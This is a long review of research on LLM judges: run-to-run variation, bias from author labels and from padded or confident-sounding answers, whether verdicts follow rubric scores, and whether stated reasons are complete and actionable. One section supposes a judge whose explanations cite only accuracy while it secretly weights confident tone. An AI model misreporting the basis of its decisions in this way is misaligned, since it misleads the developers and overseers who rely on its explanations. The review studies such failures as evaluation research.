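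A judge can give different explanations for an identical prompt. Setting the temperature to 0 does not fully prevent this, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), because a computer that processes several requests together may add numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. *The Stability Trap* (2026) ran judges repeatedly on the same material and found that their verdicts were more than 99% stable while their reasoning varied widely. Since explanations vary this much without any label change, a label change that alters the explanation but not the verdict is weak evidence of bias.

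In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 44 questions about a research paper eight times with the same prompt. The average similarity between runs was 0.664, or a drift of 0.17, about the same as the direct prompt's drift after the researchers altered a summary. This shows that a drift of this size can occur when nothing has changed. The figure gives only a rough idea of the missing baseline and cannot replace it, because answering questions about a paper is a different task from judging, and the similarity ranged widely between types of question.

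Verdicts also need a baseline for how often they change when the labels don't, especially on pairs this close. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two OpenAI judges on 29 pairs of similarly good answers. At temperature 0, an average of 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on a pair differed from its usual one, as did 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's. Some of this may be position bias, because the order of the answers varied. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. With sampling switched on, repeated judgments of summaries can vary far more. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran each of three judges three times on a test of factual consistency and measured agreement between runs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.33 and Qwen3 32B 0.79. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared the effect of rewording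 with each judge's agreement with itself across repeated runs. Across 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, but by a practically meaningful amount on only two.

### Similar words and similar reasons

Suppose a judge writes "Summary 1 is more accurate than summary 2" without labels and "Summary 2 is more accurate than summary 1" with them. The reason has reversed, but nearly all the words are the same. If the judge instead changes "it leaves out fewer key facts" to "its coverage is more complete", the reason is the same in different words. A measure of drift should be high for the first pair and low for the second, but a measure based on embeddings may well do the opposite.

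Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested software that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left a similarity of 0.9608, and the software missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar case: two sentences that differed by two words had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. The two best embedding setups that Frias tried could often tell a reversal from a paraphrase when both shared the same number of words with the original, but the test sets were small and made by one person.

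The study's other measure of explanations also uses embeddings. Each explanation scored 1 if it was closer to a description of the label favoured in that condition, 0 if it was closer to a description of the opposite label, and 0.5 if the two were equally close. Mistral averaged about 0.43 and Llama 0.25 to 0.35, while the other judges averaged between 0 and 0.10. The paper describes Mistral and Llama as the most strongly aligned with the labels, but an average below 0.5 means that most explanations were closer to the opposite label. We would need the same score for explanations written without labels to tell whether the labels moved the wording towards them. Mistral's 0.43 would be a large move towards the favoured label if its score without labels were 0.20, but a move away from it if that score were 0.60.

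It would be better to compare the reasons themselves. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asks a model to name exactly three features that drove its decision, in order of importance, then repeats the same input and counts how many of the three positions changed. Using this method on labelled and unlabelled summaries would show whether a judge replaces "accuracy" with "fluency" when a label is added, and how often it makes the same change when it sees the unlabelled summary again.

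### Scoring along criteria and Proof-Before-Preference

*Faithful or Fabricated?* tests two remedies, the simpler of which is structured chain-of-thought. According to the method section, the judge scores each summary on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and a weighted sum of the scores determines the ranking. The prompt printed in the paper names these criteria but asks only for a verdict followed by a brief explanation. It is therefore unclear whether the judges wrote any scores or whether scores determined the verdicts.

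Without labels, naming the criteria brought the judges much closer to the human checkers. They declared ties in 71% to 84% of comparisons, compared with none under the direct prompt. With true or inverted labels, ties fell to between 7% and 22%. The judges chose summary 1 in 10–21% of comparisons without labels and 66–92% with true ones, and inverting the labels changed that share by no more than about 2 points for any judge. The paper concludes that naming the criteria makes judges more susceptible to labels, because the shift towards summary 1 was 55 to 71 points, compared with 29 to 49 under the direct prompt. But judges may be equally susceptible under both prompts, because those given the direct prompt already chose summary 1 about 50% of the time without labels, so that share could hardly rise by more than 50 points, and for three of the five judges it reached 100%.

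Proof-Before-Preference divides the judgment into stages:

1. The judge writes a note on each criterion for each summary, quotes the passages that support it, and gives no verdict.
2. The notes are locked, so the judge can no longer edit them or add evidence.
3. The judge gives each summary a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
4. It adds up the scores, with equal weights unless told otherwise, and ranks the summaries by their totals. A one-sentence justification has to refer to the notes.

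With this procedure, labels had almost no effect. In every condition without a later correction, 82% to 94% of verdicts were ties, and no kind of label changed how often a judge chose summary 1 by more than one percentage point. After the labels were corrected, the judges revised 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 82% when they had only the list of criteria.

Much of this stability may come from the ties. If both paraphrases get scores of 4, 4, 5 and 5, each has a total of 18, and a label that makes one seem slightly better will not change the verdict unless it raises a score. A tie is the right answer for near-identical summaries, but a judge that called every pair a tie would do even better on these tests. The paper does not report how often Proof-Before-Preference finds the better summary when there is one, so we can't tell how much worse the method makes the judge at telling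 summaries apart. The researchers also did not measure the extra time and money it takes. Two summaries and four criteria require eight notes with quotations and eight scores, while the direct prompt needs a few sentences.

The printed prompt also shows the labels while the judge writes its notes. Locking the notes stops the judge from rewriting its evidence to suit a verdict, but a label can still influence which evidence the judge picks. A developer worried about author labels can more simply leave them out of the prompt.

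Research on other judges gives some support to having a judge reason before its verdict, though the benefits may be modest. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that deep reasoning and rubrics written by the judge itself reduced inconsistent judgments. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B labelled the opinions a model had expressed in 299 conversations, first with the original prompt and then with one that required evidence and a rationale before the verdict. This larger model gave the same verdict both times in 92% of cases, and some of the differences in the other 8% may be ordinary variation between runs.

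### Padding and a confident tone

Researchers can remove labels but not style, so they also tested the effect of changing a summary's style. In one test they padded one summary with redundant text, and in another they made its tone more assertive without changing its facts. They measured how far verdicts moved towards the altered summary, how much explanations drifted when the verdict stayed the same, and how many explanations had wording that matched the change, such as praise for "detail" after padding or "precision" after the change of tone. Each cell gives the range across the five judges.

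| Change | Prompt | Shift towards altered summary (points) | Explanation drift | Explanations matching the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Direct | 4 to 11 | 0.14 to 0.18 | 30% to 55% |
| Padding | Criteria | 9 to 14 | 0.22 to 0.28 | 48% to 70% |
| Padding | Proof-Before-Preference | 0 to 2 | 0.08 to 0.11 | 15% to 26% |
| Confident tone | Direct | 4 to 11 | 0.13 to 0.18 | 48% to 67% |
| Confident tone | Criteria | 8 to 14 | 0.22 to 0.28 | 50% to 70% |
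| Confident tone | Proof-Before-Preference | 0 to 2 | 0.08 to 0.11 | 18% to 26% |

These effects on verdicts are much smaller than those of the labels, but they matter more in practice because anyone who writes an answer can pad it or sound confident. Surprisingly, the criteria prompt favoured padded summaries most, although conciseness is one of its four criteria. The researchers suggest that a confident tone makes answers seem more fluent and authoritative to the judge, but they do not test this. They also report no confidence intervals or repeated runs, so the smaller shifts could be noise.

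Proof-Before-Preference again did best, though its low drift may be partly due to its format. Its explanation is a single sentence that has to refer to fixed notes, which leaves less room for new wording than two to four sentences of free text.

### Ignoring labels while misreporting style

A judge can be cue-invariant and still give unfaithful explanations. The invented judge bases its scores 70% on accuracy and 30% on confident tone, but its explanations give accuracy as the only criterion. Author labels have no weight in its formula, so adding, removing or inverting them changes neither its verdicts nor its explanations. It therefore satisfies both of the paper's equations for labels. The equations don't reveal that its explanations omit tone, because they hold the texts, and therefore their tone, fixed.

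Locked evidence would not necessarily expose the omission either. If a confident tone makes claims look better supported, the judge may score a confident summary higher for accuracy. The notes would then cite real passages and the verdict would follow from the scores, even though the accuracy score partly reflected tone.

The style experiments address this problem more directly but do not settle it. Between 48% and 67% of the direct prompt's explanations matched the confident tone, but the paper does not report how many would have matched it before the change. Even a large increase would only show that tone influenced the wording of the explanations. To find out whether a judge misreports the weight of style, researchers would have to vary tone and accuracy separately and measure how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. They could then compare the result with the importance each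 is given in the explanations.

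## Whether the final verdict follows the rubric

Many developers ask a judge to score an answer on each criterion in the rubric before it gives an overall verdict. These scores seem to explain the verdict better than a sentence or two of prose, because readers can see how the answer did on criteria such as correctness and style, and will assume that the judge combined the scores to reach its verdict. If it did, the scores should predict the verdict, which researchers can check without knowing which answer is better.

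### Predicting verdicts from criterion scores

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) ran this check on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users. For each question, a judge compared a model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It picked one of five labels for each criterion, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and briefly justified each choice. It then considered how much each criterion should count for that question and gave an overall verdict on the same scale, all in one reply.

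The researchers turned the labels into scores from 1 to 5 and fitted a linear regression:

overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + β₃ × safety + β₄ × conciseness + β₅ × style + error

The regression finds the weights β that make the squared errors as small as possible across all of a judge's verdicts. R² measures how well the result fits:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the verdicts from their mean)

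The unexplained variance is 1 − R². Suppose four verdicts are 1, 3, 3 and 5, and the best formula predicts 2, 2, 4 and 4. Every prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4. The verdicts' squared distances from their mean of 3 add up to 8, so 4/8, or half, of the variance is unexplained.

Feuer and colleagues also fitted a polynomial version, which adds terms for the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores. This version can represent, for example, a judge that gives style more weight when correctness is high. The table uses whichever version fits better.

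| Judge | Built-in reasoning | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | none | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | none | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B | on | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B | off | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | on | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | off | 87.4% to 90.5% |

The five criterion scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts when it judged without reasoning. All four judges date from 2024 or early 2025.

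### Other reasons for a poor fit

A low R² does not prove that a judge ignored its criterion scores. The judges were prompted to weight the criteria differently for each question, but the regression uses one set of weights for all of them. Suppose answer A is better on correctness, answer B is better on style by the same margin, and they tie on everything else. A judge that follows the prompt might pick A if the question is about mathematics and B if it asks for a poem. The criterion scores are the same in both cases but the verdicts are opposite, so no fixed formula based on those scores can predict both. The paper defines a regression with separate weights for clusters of similar questions, but its figures for unexplained variance do not use it.

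Changing the weights only matters when the criterion scores differ, though, because an answer that leads by the same margin on all five criteria wins under any weights. Feuer and colleagues report correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, which would leave little room for different weights to change a verdict. However, they don't specify in the main text whether they correlated scores for individual comparisons or models' average scores. Averages usually correlate more strongly, because differences on single questions cancel out. If they used averages, the changing weights could still explain much of the poor fit.

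A non-linear rule is a less promising explanation, because the polynomial version lowered the unexplained variance by only 2 to 4 percentage points. A polynomial cannot reproduce some rules, such as rounding to whole numbers, but rounding has a small effect. Rounding errors have a variance of about 1/12, or 8% of the total variance if the verdicts have a standard deviation of one point.

Random variation is also a weaker explanation for a poor fit here than in the experiments with author labels, because the judge writes its scores and its verdict in the same reply. If it scores an answer higher on one run than on another and its verdict changes to match, the fit stays good. Random variation worsens the fit only when it changes the verdict separately from the scores, and a judge whose verdicts often change this way is not following its scores.

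Missing scores may have affected the results for DeepSeek. When a script could not find a score in a reply, the researchers recorded "no preference". This happened with 13% and 17% of DeepSeek's criterion scores on the two sets of models for which the paper reports unexplained variance, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. Missing scores do not seem to be the main problem for QwQ-32B, because its unexplained variance without reasoning was about 60% on both sets, although 5.2% of its scores were missing on one set and only 0.8% on the other.

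Human markers' scores can also depart from a rubric, for ordinary reasons. *Autorubric* (2026) fitted the same kind of regression to teaching assistants' marks on four questions. R² was at least 0.985 on the three questions where the assistants had added up points from a rubric, but only 0.542 on the fourth. There, they had given 13 students full marks without ticking any criteria and had adjusted 51 of the 298 marks by hand. The regression left 46% of the variance in those marks unexplained, close to the 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The assistants' exceptions were recorded, but the cause of GPT-3.5 Turbo's unexplained variance is unknown.

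Arena-Hard Auto's published ranking hides the poor fit by combining each model's wins and losses into a single rating, similar to a chess player's Elo rating. When Feuer and colleagues used these ratings instead of individual verdicts, the linear formula explained 99.8% of the variance and the polynomial formula explained all of it. They conclude that the ratings create an illusion of stability. A close fit is unsurprising, because each rating combines hundreds of comparisons and much of the variation between individual verdicts cancels out. The polynomial's perfect fit may be even less informative, because the formula has 21 coefficients and the paper's sets contain only 10 to 12 models. With one data point per model, it would fit any ratings perfectly.

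A developer can guarantee that the total follows the criterion scores by computing it outside the judge, though the total is still only as informative as those scores. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), the usual method is for a judge to decide separately whether an answer meets each criterion and for a program to add up the results with fixed, normally equal weights. Proof-Before-Preference also bases its ranking on a sum of criterion scores. A formula may even use the criteria better than the judge does. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), formulas with weights fitted to six attributes predicted the reference verdicts 1.75 to 2.80 percentage points better than three judges with the same attributes in their rubrics.

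### Criterion scores that barely differ

Suppose a judge scores answers on correctness and style, and we want to know which affects its verdict more. The table compares a judge that gives correctness 90% of the weight with one that gives style 90%.

| | Correctness | Style | Overall, 90% correctness | Overall, 90% style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Answer 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
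| Answer 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Answer 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

The two judges have opposite priorities, but their totals differ only on answer 4. If nearly all answers resemble the first three, R² will be high for both judges, but their breakdowns will reveal almost nothing about their priorities, because five scores that always rise and fall together carry little more information than one.

When two criteria in a regression have a correlation of r, the variance of their estimated weights is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. For r = 0.93, the variance is 1/(1 − 0.865) = 7.4 times as large, which makes the margins of error 2.7 times as wide.

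A judge's scores on different criteria can be strongly correlated even if it doesn't confuse the criteria, because some answers are better in every respect. This is likely with the models that Feuer and colleagues compared. Two of their three sets include both GPT-4 and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 whose answers will often be wrong, incomplete and badly written, so a careful human would also give them low scores on everything. According to the rubric, short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, which also contributes to the correlation. To show that the judges mix up the criteria, the researchers would need answers that are good on one criterion and bad on another, such as a correct answer in clumsy prose.

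Educational researchers call this confusion between criteria a halo effect, and they have ways to separate it from real differences in quality. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, score 977 Portuguese school essays on five competencies. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to estimate each essay's quality and each judge's strictness, then measured how far the remaining errors correlated across competencies. With a halo effect, a judge that scores an essay too high on grammar tends to score it too high on argument as well. In the planned comparison, the judges' halo was at least as strong as that of trained human raters, but a later check that used the same marking scheme for both found no credible excess. Scoring each competency in a separate call halved the halo, so asking for all the scores at once inflates the correlations.

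Feuer and colleagues also scored each criterion on its own. The scores changed greatly but the ranking of the models stayed much the same, so they conclude that scoring all the criteria in a single reply did not cause the failures they found. The stable ranking is weak evidence for this, because it does not show whether scores on different criteria were still as strongly correlated.

### How much detailed instructions change

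Another approach is to vary how much detail about the criterion the prompt includes. If the judge's scores depend on the rubric, they should get closer to those of human raters who applied the same rubric as the prompt includes more of it. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eight datasets in which people had rated summaries, stories, conversations and solutions to problems on 34 criteria. It compared three prompts. The generic prompt asked for a quality score from 1 to 5, the second also named the criterion, and the full rubric also defined the criterion and described what deserved each score.

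They compared these prompts with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text. The model reads the task and the answer, and we record the probability p it gives to each of the answer's N tokens, given everything before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. Measuring perplexity requires no instructions about quality, so any agreement with human ratings must come from what the model has learned about ordinary text. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the human ratings, averaged over all criteria. Perplexity was not available for the two GPT models.

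| Judge | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Name of criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

In a simple average across the six judges, naming the criterion raised the correlation by 0.04, and adding the rest of the rubric raised it by only another 0.02. For Mistral, perplexity did better than any prompt.

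The results behind these averages vary widely by task. The full rubric helped most with unusual criteria and harder material. For one set of stories, the correlation rose from 0.193 with the generic prompt to 0.340 with the full rubric, and for step-by-step reasoning it rose from 0.294 to 0.392. Perplexity did best on the surface quality of the text. Its correlation with human ratings of readability was 0.731, compared with 0.341 for judges given the full rubric. It did much worse than those judges on conversations (0.189 against 0.426), where a fluent reply may still be irrelevant.

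These results don't show that GPT-4 Turbo ignores rubrics. If it already interprets "coherence" roughly as the human raters do, a definition would make little difference. Correlation also misses some benefits of a better prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), for example, found that detailed criteria made judges' scores more consistent. To tell whether a judge follows the rubric or its default standards happen to match it, researchers need a rubric that departs from those standards.

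### Changing the criterion to reverse the winner

Uyar (2026), in the self-published *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, built such a test from groups of four related items called criterion families. The question and the two candidate answers are the same throughout a family, and only the criterion varies:

- a base criterion, under which one answer wins;
- two rewordings with the same meaning, so the same answer should win;
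- a changed criterion, under which the other answer should win.

In the QA-Key task, the criterion is an official answer key, and the changed version of the key contains a wrong answer. For a question about the currency of São Tomé and Príncipe, the changed key listed "Eastern Caribbean dollar", but Qwen2.5 14B still picked the dobra, the real currency. The verdict did not follow the criterion, though a user might welcome it.

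In the other task, BioRubric, the rubric doesn't conflict with the facts. Each family has two short biographies of the same person, which give the same occupation but differ in one other fact. For example, one lists Loretta Graziano Breuning's field of work as happiness, and the other lists it as management. The original rubric gives more weight to one of these facts, and the changed rubric gives more weight to the other. Because both biographies are true, the judge has to use the rubric to choose between them.

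Uyar tested two small models from 2024 as judges on 600 families per task. Uyar presented the answers in both orders and recorded the probabilities each judge gave to "A" and "B" as the next token, rather than having it write a reply. Uyar then counted the answer with the higher average log-probability as the judge's choice.

| Task | Judge | Base criterion correct | All four correct | Changed criterion correct, if base correct | Both rewordings correct, if base correct |
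|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-Key | Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| QA-Key | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 100% |
| BioRubric | Qwen2.5 14B | 78.3% | 49.8% | 74.0% | 89.6% |
| BioRubric | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 21.7% | 42.9% | 77.5% |

The judges nearly always followed the answer key, even when it was wrong. On BioRubric, they did fairly well on the base criterion but often failed on other items in the same family. Uyar emphasizes the gap between accuracy on the base criterion and the share of families with all four items right, which is 29 percentage points for Qwen and 51 for Llama. Part of this gap is expected, because getting four items right is harder than getting one right. If Qwen had got each item right 78.3% of the time, its rate on the base criterion, and independently of the others, it would have got all four right in 0.783⁴ = 38% of families. It actually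 did so in 49.8%, while Llama's 21.7% is below the 28% that the same calculation gives for it.

Comparing changed criteria with reworded ones gives better evidence. When Llama had the base item right, it followed the changed criterion only 42.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing, but got both rewordings right 77.5% of the time. The pattern is the same but weaker for Qwen. Both judges underreacted to a change in meaning more often than they overreacted to a change in wording.

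Uyar examined 50 failures per judge and attributed 36 of Llama's and 34 of Qwen's to the order of the biographies, though a failure that also had another cause still counted as an order effect. Llama picked whichever biography came first 92% of the time, and swapping the order changed its choice for 94% of items. It reached 72.7% on the base items only because averaging over both orders cancels out the preference for first place and reveals a weaker preference for the right biography. A developer who ran each comparison once would have got verdicts little better than chance. Qwen still had a gap of 22 points on the 184 families where its choices did not depend on order, so order explains only part of its failure. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges from 2026 react much less to order, so these judges may do better on this test.

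Telling the judges more firmly to follow the criterion helped Qwen but hurt Llama on BioRubric. The share of families with all four items correct rose from 49.8% to 67.0% for Qwen and fell from 21.7% to 13.2% for Llama, which now picked the first biography 99% of the time.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on more realistic material in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by clinicians, and had a language model reverse the meaning of one criterion for each. The judge, Qwen2.5 7B, had to decide whether the same answer met the original criterion and the reversed one. Its decision changed for only 16.8% of the answers by one model and 32.2% of those by another. Some of the unchanged decisions may be correct, depending on how the criteria were reversed. For example, an answer that doesn't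 mention doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but the judge and the model that wrote those criteria were both small, which leaves a lot of room for error.

Judges can also react too little when the answer changes but the criterion stays the same. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), seven judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts when only the surface of a text changed, but 0.319 for responding when the property they were judging changed.

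Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested newer judges and measured the baseline that many of these studies lack. They kept the rubric's descriptions but reversed the numbers, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent", and converted the resulting scores back to the original scale. They also ran the original rubric twice to see how often a judge agreed with itself, and subtracted one rate from the other:

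deficit = agreement between two runs of the original rubric − agreement between the original and reversed rubrics

Gemma 4 31B's ratings of summaries agreed under the original and reversed scales 81% of the time, and GPT-5.4's agreed 82% of the time. When the rubric stayed the same, Gemma repeated its own scores 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86%. Reversing the scale therefore reduced agreement by 17 points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4, whose disagreement was mostly ordinary variation between runs. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the drop exceeded the researchers' 2-point threshold in 30 of 35 cases. GPT-5.4's drop was below 5 points on four benchmarks but 16 points on the one with a ten-point scale.

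GPT-4o-mini had the largest deficit on three of the five benchmarks, including 25 points for summaries. Yet in the regressions by Feuer and colleagues, its verdicts fitted its own criterion scores better than any other judge's did. The tasks differ, and few real rubrics use 1 for excellent, but the contrast shows why a good fit is not enough. A judge can combine its criterion scores fairly consistently even when those scores depend on something other than what the rubric means.

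## Whether acting on a model's stated reasons changes its decision

A natural response to a low score is to fix whatever the judge's explanation mentions and resubmit the answer. If the explanation named what decided the score, the score should change. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) ran this kind of test on denied requests, such as applications for public housing, instead of graded answers. Fixed rules decided each request, and the 20 language models in the study only explained the denials.

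The study therefore cannot show whether a judge's rationale reflects how that judge reached its verdict, and its failure rates do not apply to judges. It has the advantage that a computer can determine exactly whether acting on an explanation would succeed, which is rarely possible when a judge rates essays or chatbot answers. The main lesson still applies to judges, because any decision with several causes can have an explanation that is true but useless to act on. The study also provides some direct evidence about judges, since Arunkumar had three of them rate the explanations.

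### A true reason that does not help

Under the US public housing rules in the study, a family is ineligible if its net assets exceed $100,000 or it already owns a suitable home. One family was ineligible on both grounds. Gemma 4 12B explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will still be ineligible because it owns a suitable home.

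Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into small programs. Three cover US benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid) and four control access to software, for example who may edit a document. Each program uses 5 to 10 facts with a few possible values each, so a computer can check every combination. A "reason" is a smallest set of facts that guarantees a denial whatever the other facts are. An explanation passes the test if some change to the facts it cites would get the request approved, with the other facts and the request itself unchanged. This is equivalent to a simple condition:

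an explanation passes ⇔ the changeable facts it cites include at least one from every reason

The family was denied for two reasons, {assets} and {home}, so citing only the assets leaves out the home. Reasons can also overlap. Suppose a user can't edit a file because it is locked and they are not an administrator, and also because it is archived and they are not an administrator. "You are not an administrator" is then enough, because that fact is part of both reasons.

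Overlap of this kind was rare. In six of the seven rule systems, no single reason was enough in 95% to 100% of the denials with several reasons. The exception was a policy for code repositories, where the reasons share a fact about the user's role.

For each system, Arunkumar drew 30 denials with one reason and 30 with several. The models received the rules, the request and the decision, and wrote five explanations of each denial for an audit log, each two to four sentences long. The larger models explained only the denials with several reasons. Another model then listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons. Arunkumar also labelled 200 of the explanations by hand, and the model's lists led to the same result as the hand labels 95% of the time.

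### How often the explanations passed

The table shows results for 11 of the 20 models on denials with several reasons. The second column gives the share of explanations that included a reason from the rule system's record of the decision.

| Model | Named a recorded reason | Passed | Passed when asked to name every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 88% | 23% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 31% | 55% |
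| Qwen3 14B | 92% | 40% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 82% | 70% | 84% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83% | 77% | 93% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80% | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 92% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 96% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 99% | 99% |

How often a model named a recorded reason poorly predicted how often its explanations passed. Gemma 3 12B named a recorded reason more often than Gemma 4 31B did, but its explanations passed less than a quarter as often. Even when an explanation named at least one complete reason, acting on it would have left the denial in place 37% of the time.

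Every group of models did worse as the number of reasons grew:

| Reasons for the denial | 11 small open models | Same models, asked to name every rule | Four open models with reasoning on | Five frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The last row is based on only 34 denials, but the decline is steady. Results also varied by rule system. When a denial had several reasons, the small models' explanations passed 91% of the time for the code repositories, where reasons overlap, but only about 20% of the time for public housing and student aid.

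These rates partly reflect how many facts a model cites, because an explanation that lists every changeable fact passes whenever any explanation can. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cited 4.9 facts on average, and the same number drawn at random from the case would have passed 45% of the time. When Arunkumar drew at random only from facts that belonged to some reason, the draws did about as well as the frontier models and better than all 11 small ones. The frontier models apparently succeed by citing enough relevant facts rather than by picking the most useful ones.

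The test is also lenient, since an explanation can pass without proposing the change that would work. Arunkumar asked three small models to tell the person exactly what to change, then reran the rules with those changes. The request went through for only 17% to 21% of the explanations, although 25% to 34% passed the test. Asking for advice did not raise the models' pass rates, but asking them to name every rule did. Giving them the complete list of reasons raised the three models' average pass rate to 95%.

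### LLM judges as checkers of explanations

A developer who can't compute the right result might ask an LLM judge to check the explanations. Arunkumar tested three judges on 2,800 explanations each. The judges saw the case, the rules, the decision and the explanation, and gave three ratings from 1 to 5:

- whether the stated reasons were true of the case under the rules;
- whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons and nothing else;
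- how good the explanation was overall for the person whose request had failed.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a rating separates explanations that pass from those that fail. If we pick one of each at random, it is the probability that the passing explanation has the higher rating, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(passing rated higher) + ½ × P(equal ratings)

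An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three passing explanations get ratings of 5, 5 and 4, and two failing ones get 5 and 4. Of the six possible pairs of a passing and a failing explanation, the passing one has the higher rating in two, the failing one has the higher rating in one, and three are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (2 + 1.5) / 6 = 0.58. All five ratings are high, but they are little help in predicting which explanations pass.

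The judges' ratings for correct reasons were much like this:

| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | AUROC, correct reasons | AUROC, would acting on it work | AUROC, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

When Arunkumar compared only explanations by the same model, the AUROC for correct reasons fell to between 0.51 and 0.55. Judge error does not fully explain these low values. For example, Gemma 4 12B's explanation of the housing denial is true, so it deserves a high correctness rating. But the correctness ratings also barely separated explanations that named a recorded reason from those that did not (0.54 to 0.56). Judges asked only whether the reasons are correct approve nearly every explanation.

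The direct question about the outcome worked far better for two of the judges. The quality ratings did almost as well, helped by coming right after that question. When GPT-6 Luna answered each question separately on 700 of the explanations, its AUROC dropped from 0.94 to 0.89 for quality but stayed at about 0.97 for the outcome question. Qwen3.8 27B was much weaker on the outcome question, and a developer could not have known this without an exact check.

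The prompt contained all the rules, so the judges could in principle work out the outcome. A model checking another judge's rationale for an essay score would instead have to predict how that judge would react to a revised essay. This experiment provides no evidence that GPT-6 Luna would reach 0.97 on that task.

### True, complete and actionable reasons

"Your assets exceed the limit" is a true but incomplete explanation of the housing denial. "Your assets exceed the limit and you own a home" is complete, because it gives every reason, and actionable, because the family can change both facts. If a family member also had a conviction that permanently bars admission, an explanation naming all three facts would be complete but not actionable, because the family could do nothing to become eligible. In the public housing program, 86% of the combinations of facts that give several reasons for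 denial include a permanent obstacle like this, though these combinations are theoretical and not a sample of applicants.

Acting on an explanation can also work when the explanation is incomplete, as with "you are not an administrator". Of the explanations that passed Arunkumar's test, 23% left out at least one reason. Checking whether an explanation is complete therefore can't replace testing whether acting on it would work.

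Judges also have trouble telling whether a justification is complete. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models apply written rules to cases and checked their reasoning against the grounds each decision required. In one example, a model correctly rejects a claim but cites a missed deadline, which a waiver had excused, instead of the lack of coverage. On average, 40% of the correct decisions came with an incomplete justification. The researchers then tested whether 14 LLM judges and three reward models could tell complete justifications from incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest AUROC, 0.70, when the test included wrong decisions. Its AUROC was only 0.53 among correct decisions, which suggests that it was mostly detecting wrong decisions. The best of the 17 reached 0.58 among correct decisions.

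Some of this weakness may come from the labels, which agreed with human reviewers only 84% of the time. But a reward model that Zhao and colleagues trained on the labels reached 0.69, so the existing judges were missing something that a model could learn.

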